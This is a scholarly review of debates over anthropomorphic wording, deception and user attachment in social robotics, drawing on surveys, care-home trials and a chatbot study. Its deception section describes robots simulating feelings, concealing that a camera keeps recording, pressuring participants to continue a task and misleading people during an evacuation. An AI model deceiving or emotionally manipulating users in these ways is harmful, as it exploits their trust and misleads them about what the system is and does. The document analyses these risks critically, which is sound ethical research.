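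The second defence is that researchers can define their terms. Hildt accepts that on a suitable definition it may be perfectly correct to say that a robot is conscious. But she worries that the word would then mean two different things, and that people would expect more from a "conscious" robot than it could deliver. She wants a new terminology to avoid this interference with human usage. Practice in the field suggests she is right not to rely on definitions. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* cites a review of 57 studies that found seven definitions of "anthropomorphism", though the most common practice was to give none.

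Taken strictly, though, her demand is too strong. English speakers already talk of killing engines and abusing privileges without confusing anyone about murder or cruelty. Interference is likely only where a listener could reasonably take the word in its human sense, and researchers can usually avoid this easily in their papers. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that moves away when a person approaches. One observer might think it frightened and another might think it polite, and they say that such interpretations can all be valid at once. That is true of what the observers perceive, but as descriptions of the robot, "frightened" and "polite" imply different capacities, and a researcher can simply write that it moved away.

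Phillips and de Visser also doubt that anyone could completely eliminate anthropomorphism, which they see as a default way of making sense of the world. They distinguish it from humanlike design because people sometimes see a mind in a plain machine and sometimes don't see one in a humanlike robot. People's responses therefore show how they interpret a robot, but don't by themselves reveal anything about its design. This supports Hildt's point that capabilities matter. Her proposal about terminology only requires researchers to stop writing as if such attributions were true, so people could still anthropomorphise robots.

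Phillips and de Visser would rather guide anthropomorphism than try to prevent it. In earlier research, facial features led people to credit robots with feelings and moral judgement, while bodies and hands suggested physical abilities. A hospital might therefore want a robot without the facial cues that make it look like a moral decision-maker. Hildt could welcome that, but she has more reason to object to Phillips and de Visser's claim that a robot meant to encourage anthropomorphism has succeeded if people respond as its designers intended. This takes the designers' goal for granted, although they also ask whether people have benefited.

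A similar dispute exists in law. Berzuk and colleagues describe what Richards and Smart call the "android fallacy", the mistake of inferring from a robot's humanlike form that it has free will or other mental capacities. Richards and Smart want legislators to base laws on what robots are, regardless of what they seem to be. Kate Darling replies that the public will anthropomorphise robots anyway, so the law should take this into account. The android fallacy is a factual mistake about robots, whereas someone can commit Hildt's robotistic fallacy even with all the facts right.

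### Whether social robots deceive

Hildt raises deception only once, asking of the jelly-bean experiment, "In how far is there deception involved?", and does not answer the question. One difficulty is whether deception requires intent, and Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that it does not. The edible viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it has the markings of the monarch, which they avoid, though nobody planned this. Some people with dementia come to believe that an ordinary toy doll is a real baby, and would even give up their bed for it. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot likewise deceives anyone who comes to believe from its looks or behaviour that it has feelings, whatever its makers intended.

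Deception in this sense is very common. Critics such as Sorell and Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking it is a real human or animal. Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects and do not condemn all of it. A show robot can be harmless fun, and a robot seal may comfort someone with dementia. They consider deception wrong when it leads to harm, for example because people trust a robot with decisions it cannot make. A robot looking after children might not be able to tell a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster. Sharkey and Sharkey concede that some of the risks to children are speculative, because it would be unethical to run the experiments.

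They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen, and mention descriptions of Cozmo as having "real emotions". For sensitive uses such as childcare, they want manufacturers to prove that a robot is beneficial before anyone may use it.

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. The first concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about their health to sell unnecessary treatment, and he thinks the ordinary rules for human deception cover it. In *superficial state deception*, a robot signals a capacity or feeling it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a capacity it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it betrayal. Simulated feeling would fall under superficial state deception,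 but his ethical behaviourism implies that it usually isn't deception at all. A robot's sign of affection may be false if the rest of its behaviour contradicts it, but not merely because it comes from a robot.

Berzuk and colleagues object that people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much. In studies they cite, robots led people to take a wrong turn during an evacuation and to pour orange juice over a plant.

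Danaher also proposes asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man courts a woman through another. Hildt asks a very similar question about who initiates an attempt at persuasion, and Danaher's question is worth asking even if he is wrong about simulated feelings.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, argue that people can respond emotionally to a robot without believing anything false about it. On their account, a social robot depicts a character, much as a puppet does. People hear the humanoid robot Asimo's voice as coming from its mouth, although it comes from its chest, just as they hear a ventriloquist's voice as coming from the dummy. Viewers who cry at the film *Steel Magnolias* know that the story is fiction, and owners who become attached to the robot dog AIBO know that it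 is artificial, but the emotions are real in both cases.

This suggests a better defence of the wording Hildt dislikes than the two she considers. "Cozmo is sad" might be true as a statement about a character, just as "Hamlet is angry" is. The line about simulated feelings would still be misleading, because it makes a claim about the machine.

Several commentators, including Emily Cross, whose work Hildt criticises, reply that people treat robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer answer that saying people see a robot "as" a real agent implies that it isn't one. But the disagreement is about what users believe, and a point about wording cannot settle it. Clark and Fischer's account best fits adults who understand from the start that the robot is a performance. A small child or a person with dementia may not understand this. A robot may also ask its user to do something real, such as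 take medication, while a theatre audience only has to watch. And a user who knows that the character is fictional may not know that the robot is recording.

Disclosure seems the obvious remedy for deception. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* ranks robots by what they claim about themselves. At Level 0 they claim nothing humanlike. At Level 1 they have humanlike features but make clear that they are machines. At Level 2 they present themselves as having their own aims and do not correct the impression, and at Level 3 they claim emotions or a lasting self. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, but if it adds that it is a robot and cannot really love things, it is at Level 1. The framework makes Level 1 the standard for most uses and allows Level 3 only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide, with the user's prior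 consent.

The robot that said a guess would make it happy falls close to Level 3 in the framework. Saunderson, one of the original experimenters, is also one of the framework's three authors, and so gave Hildt's question a fairly direct answer five years after she asked it. That answer depends on Hildt's argument about capabilities. The framework calls artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" at present, yet is agnostic about AI sentience in a footnote. If nobody knows whether a machine has feelings, denying outright that it does may be as unjustified as claiming that it does.

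Disclosure may not be enough. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constant reminders that a robot is a machine would stop people from becoming attached to it, and suspect that the reminders might spoil the comfort it gives. Berzuk and colleagues argue that informed consent requires people to understand what they are told and be able to act on it. They describe an experiment in which a robot urged participants to continue a tedious task whenever they tried to stop. Almost half obeyed, even though they knew they could quit at any time. Some said they complied because they knew the robot was a machine and thought it could not respond to anything unexpected.

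Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to bars, which are legally required to protect the customers whose drinking they profit from. They also advise designers that a robot should differ from what it seems to be only in ways that have little bearing on the decision to use it.

Hildt's argument doesn't depend on social robots deceiving anyone. She could accept Clark and Fischer's account in full, because an adult who knows that a robot's plea is a performance may still give in to it, and may prefer not to face such pleas at all. Her argument does need Sharkey and Sharkey's principle that harm to people counts whatever the makers intended, and Danaher's question about whose motives the robot serves strengthens it. She has to reject Danaher's conclusion that a robot can be a genuine friend purely because of how it behaves, since that would erase her distinction between simulation and a relationship.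 But the charge of a robotistic fallacy doesn't depend on that distinction, because even if robots had feelings, people might reasonably want to treat them differently from other people.

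## What people want from robots and how they live with them

Researchers can ask people whether they want to treat robots as they treat one another, but Hildt says researchers rarely ask. She also expects people's interactions with robots in everyday life to be less orderly than those in the experiments.

### Friend, assistant or butler

Her first claim overlooks some early work. In 2005, Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues asked 28 students and staff at the University of Hertfordshire what they would want from a robot at home (*What is a Robot Companion*). The participants first met PeopleBot, a human-sized but mechanical-looking robot, in a mock living room. When asked to choose one or more roles for a future robot companion, 79% chose assistant, 71% machine or appliance, 46% servant, and fewer than 18% friend. Nearly everyone wanted the robot to vacuum, but only 11% wanted it to look after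 their children.

Participants' views on humanlike design depended on the feature. While 71% wanted the robot to communicate in a humanlike way, only 36% wanted it to behave like a human and 29% wanted it to look like one. Nine in ten wanted its behaviour to be predictable. The sample was small and came from one university, and meeting a mechanical-looking robot first may have influenced the answers. Still, the study separates wanting to talk to a robot from wanting its company, which arguments for humanlike design tend to conflate. People may want to use ordinary speech with a robot because it is convenient.

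A much larger survey, reported in Arras and Cerqui's *Do we want to share our lives and bodies with robots?* (2005), also found little demand for robots that look human. Of 2,042 people questioned as they left a robotics pavilion at the 2002 Swiss national exhibition, only 19% preferred a robot with a humanoid appearance, while 47% did not and 35% were undecided. The preference for a humanoid robot fell with age, from 29% of those under 18 to 10% of those over 65, but willingness to accept a robot's help after losing some independence rose with age, from 70% to 90%.

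Arras and Cerqui also asked people whether help from a person or a robot would make them feel more autonomous if they could no longer manage daily life alone. About half chose a person and 27% chose a robot. Among those over 65, 68% chose a person. Older people's high acceptance of care robots is therefore compatible with preferring human help.

The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys reached far more people with blunter questions. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed face-to-face interviews with 80,396 people in 27 countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017. On a scale from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable), the average in 2017 was 4.2 for having a robot assist at work and 3.3 for having one provide "services and companionship" to elderly and infirm people. The figure for work had been 5.1 in 2012. In the United Kingdom, 61% of respondents in 2012 named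 the care of children, elderly and disabled people as an area in which robots should be banned, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*

These surveys partly support Hildt's complaint, because interviewers asked Europeans where they would allow robots but hardly asked how they would like to interact with them. One question combined services and companionship, so a respondent who would welcome a robot that fetches medicine but not one that offers friendship could not say so. The description interviewers read out mentioned factory helpers, cleaners and rescue machines, none of which is a social robot.

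More recent surveys are not much better. The European Commission's *Paper on public perception of robots in healthcare* (2024) describes a survey of about 1,000 EU citizens that covered 26 possible functions. Companionship was a separate item, but the survey still treated it as one of the jobs a robot might do. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60% of respondents view "robots and AI at work" positively, but this category combines physical robots with software.

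### Looks, speech, emotion and role

For *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars*, Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025) asked fewer people more detailed questions. They interviewed ten people who had overseen social robots in customer service in Dubai. The interviewees looked at six types of robot and judged how well their customers would accept each. The table shows how many interviewees rated each type at least 7 out of 10 or named it as a preferred option.

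| Type of robot | Interviewees in favour (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Clearly robotic, with a humanlike body and face | 9 |
| Lifelike android | 5 |
| Cartoonish | 5 |
| Robotic, with few human features | 3 |
| Animal-shaped | 3 |
| Android with visible machinery | 0 |

The Swiss and Dubai results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the questions were different. The Swiss visitors were thinking of a robot that would help them personally, while the Dubai interviewees were thinking of one that would greet or guide strangers. The interviewees were also predicting what other people would accept, and Hildt thinks researchers too readily make acceptance their goal. Several interviewees said that whether the robot did its job mattered more than how it looked.

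Robot developers often consult people who will use robots in their work, but not the people who will meet them. *Quori* (Specian, Mead and colleagues, 2021) describes a humanoid robot with a "community-informed" design. The community consisted of HRI researchers, 37 in one survey and 50 in another, who preferred a cartoon-like character to a more humanlike or animal-like one. Consulting researchers is reasonable for a research tool, but Quori also spent months in the Philadelphia Museum of Art, where visitors met a robot whose appearance specialists had chosen.

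The most consistent preference is for speech. All ten Dubai interviewees wanted a robot that customers could talk to, and seven of them wanted it to have a screen as well. The researchers surveyed for Quori also preferred spoken dialogue.

The evidence on emotion is more limited. In an online survey of 218 students, *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* found that more humanlike facial expressions made a household robot more likeable, while a more humanlike appearance had no such effect on its own. But a student may like a smiling robot without wanting one that acts hurt when its owner ignores it. Some of the Dubai interviewees would not let a robot handle complaints, because it would be bad at managing people's feelings or customers might think the company was not taking them seriously. None of these studies reports what people think of a robot that uses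 emotion to change their minds.

The Hertfordshire participants preferred a robot as an assistant rather than a friend, which fits the European unease about robots in care. Hildt's claim needs narrowing because researchers had asked people what robots should do and look like well before 2021, but had paid much less attention to how far people want robots to influence them.

### Why preferences do not settle the question

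If a designer argued that engineers should build a certain kind of robot because people want it, the argument would have the same gap as the robotistic fallacy. It would still need the premise that satisfying the preference is good, all things considered.

People's inexperience with robots is one reason to doubt that premise. Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports that 87% of EU citizens had never used a robot. Two years later, 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those without, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. Using robots may make people like them, or people who already like robots may be more likely to use them. People also prefer designs they already know. One Dubai interviewee favoured the humanlike robotic type because it was "the type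 that I would expect".

People also disagree about whether robots should look human. In the Swiss survey, 25% of French speakers wanted a humanoid robot, compared with 16% of German speakers, and the Dubai interviewees split evenly over androids. A household can choose the robot it prefers, but everyone on a hospital ward has to deal with the same one. Even if most of them wanted it, the robot might not be acceptable for a frightened patient who did not.

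People may also want something that harms them. Dautenhahn and colleagues report Pransky's warning that a robot nanny could lead a child to see interacting with robots as the norm, and that a robot assistant could make people feel robots are easier to deal with than other people. A user might be entirely satisfied with such an assistant, so it would appear successful in a satisfaction survey.

Hildt leaves room for these problems by asking which roles people want for robots "individually and as a society", a question that calls for argument as well as polling. Surveys are still useful for challenging designers who claim to be giving people what they want. A designer of humanoid robots who claims this has to explain why so few of the Swiss visitors wanted one.

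### Models other than the human

If people want help more than humanlike company, designers may need a model other than humans. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, suggests animals. In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, she points out that people have used oxen to plough, pigeons to carry mail and dolphins to find mines because these animals can do things that people cannot. She thinks robots should likewise supplement human abilities, and that people who expect a robot to behave like a human will be disappointed.

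Darling recommends comparing robots to animals as a way of thinking about them, so the Dubai interviewees' low opinion of animal-shaped robots is not evidence against her view. (One said that using a robot dog for deliveries would be "like slavery for animals".) Her comparison suits robots that fetch, carry or search better than robots that talk. Animals can't hold a conversation, and speech is the humanlike feature people most often ask for. She also admits that people have treated animals inconsistently, protecting the ones they find cute, and might come to care more about a robot that feels nothing than about a slug in the garden.

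In *Delineating the Hybridity of Robotic Artifacts*, Rozendaal and Levillain (2026) showed 103 members of a Dutch product-testing panel silent, black-and-white videos of six robots, including the humanoid NAO, a Roomba vacuum cleaner, an industrial arm and a lamp with birdlike features. From questionnaire answers, they identified three ways of seeing a robot: as a product to use, as a social actor, and as something animate. One robot can invite more than one of these views, and Rozendaal and Levillain want designers to use this deliberately. A household object might work as a tool at one moment and seem to have intentions at the next. They suggest that expressive movement, without a face or other obvious human features, may allow such shifts and keep the robot from seeming eerie.

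This approach fits the evidence that people switch between social and mechanical responses to the same robot. It also gives designers more options than adding or removing human features. But participants only interpreted silent videos, so the study could not test speech or show which robots they wanted to live with. A hybrid design also would not necessarily satisfy Hildt, because a lamp that seems to have intentions may influence its owner as effectively as a robot with a face.

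### Attachment in everyday life

Hildt cites a 2011 chapter by the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. Scheutz argued that people become attached even to robots not designed to be sociable, partly because they move around and seem to act on their own. The bond is one-way because the robot feels nothing in return. Whoever controls the robot could exploit the bond, for example by having it persuade its owner to buy something.

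Darling gives similar examples. People name their Roombas and feel bad for them when they get stuck, and soldiers have become attached to bomb-disposal robots. She is less worried than Scheutz because animals gave soldiers great comfort in war, even though some soldiers made bad decisions to save a dog or a horse. If people can become attached to a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, making robots less humanlike will not be enough to prevent one-sided bonds.

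A Roomba can also affect how the members of a household deal with one another. In *How Robotic Products Become Social Products* (2007), Jodi Forlizzi studied six families, giving some a Roomba and others an ordinary lightweight vacuum cleaner. The ordinary cleaner changed little, but the Roomba led family members who had previously left the cleaning to someone else to take part. This bears directly on Hildt's question about relations between people, and it shows that a robot can improve those relations without simulating a person. Six families are too few, however, to establish how common the effect is.

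The evidence from care homes is stronger, but it concerns a different question. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial of the robot seal PARO with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Over ten weeks, some residents had regular sessions with PARO, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some had their usual care. On some measures, PARO increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents engaged with it more. A soft toy may therefore provide much of the comfort. Each resident spent the sessions alone with the seal, so the trial provides little evidence about relations with staff, family or other residents.

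Long studies of companion robots in homes can be very small. In *Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues followed eight people for a month and a half as they interacted with an artificial agent in several bodies, only one of which could move around. They studied how movement affects people's view of the robot, which again is not Hildt's question. But research in everyday settings is growing. *Towards HRI of everyday life* (Zawieska, Obaid and Johal, 2025) introduces a collection that includes a study of robots giving medication advice in pharmacies.

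A delivery robot in Dubai best illustrates Hildt's prediction. One person whom Aymerich-Franch and colleagues interviewed had seen the same robot at work at the Expo 2020 world fair and in a residential area. At the fair, visitors of all ages talked to it, tried to give it orders and constantly blocked its way. A recorded announcement that it was making a delivery did not help, and if it tried to go round people, they kept playing with it. Stopping until they got bored worked best. In the residential area, where it worked for a year and a half, people played with it less and understood that it was there to deliver things.

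This is one person's recollection, but it supports Hildt's view that a setting can change an interaction completely. It also complicates her prediction, because although the fair was messier than an experiment, daily life was calmer than the fair, and people seem to have treated the robot less like a social partner once it had an ordinary job. Short encounters with an unfamiliar robot may therefore exaggerate how socially people will treat it later.

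The makers of companion robots can also withdraw them. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Its $799 children's robot, Moxie, relied on the company's servers and was going to stop working. Parents had to explain this to children who had become fond of it, and Embodied gave them a letter to help. The company later released software that let owners keep their robots running. The case has some bearing on Hildt's question, because the children's attachment to a product forced a difficult conversation on their parents. It does not show whether Moxie made those children better or worse at getting on with other people.

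### Evidence from chatbots

A large trial of chatbots did measure contact with other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Hildt's article is about robots, and chatbots have no bodies, so the results apply to her question only by analogy.

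People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but the difference shrank with heavy use. This is the most direct evidence here on whether artificial company displaces human company, but it does not establish that displacement occurs. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more. Every participant also used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one.

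A physical robot might create a stronger bond than a chatbot on a phone by moving, making eye contact or responding to touch, but it might also be harder to use privately at all hours. Łukasik and Gut (2025) point out in *From robots to chatbots* that the distinction between the two is becoming less sharp, because robots such as Pepper can now use ChatGPT to hold a conversation. In a shared home, other people could overhear that conversation, join in or object to it. A trial in which people type or talk to a chatbot cannot show what difference that would make.
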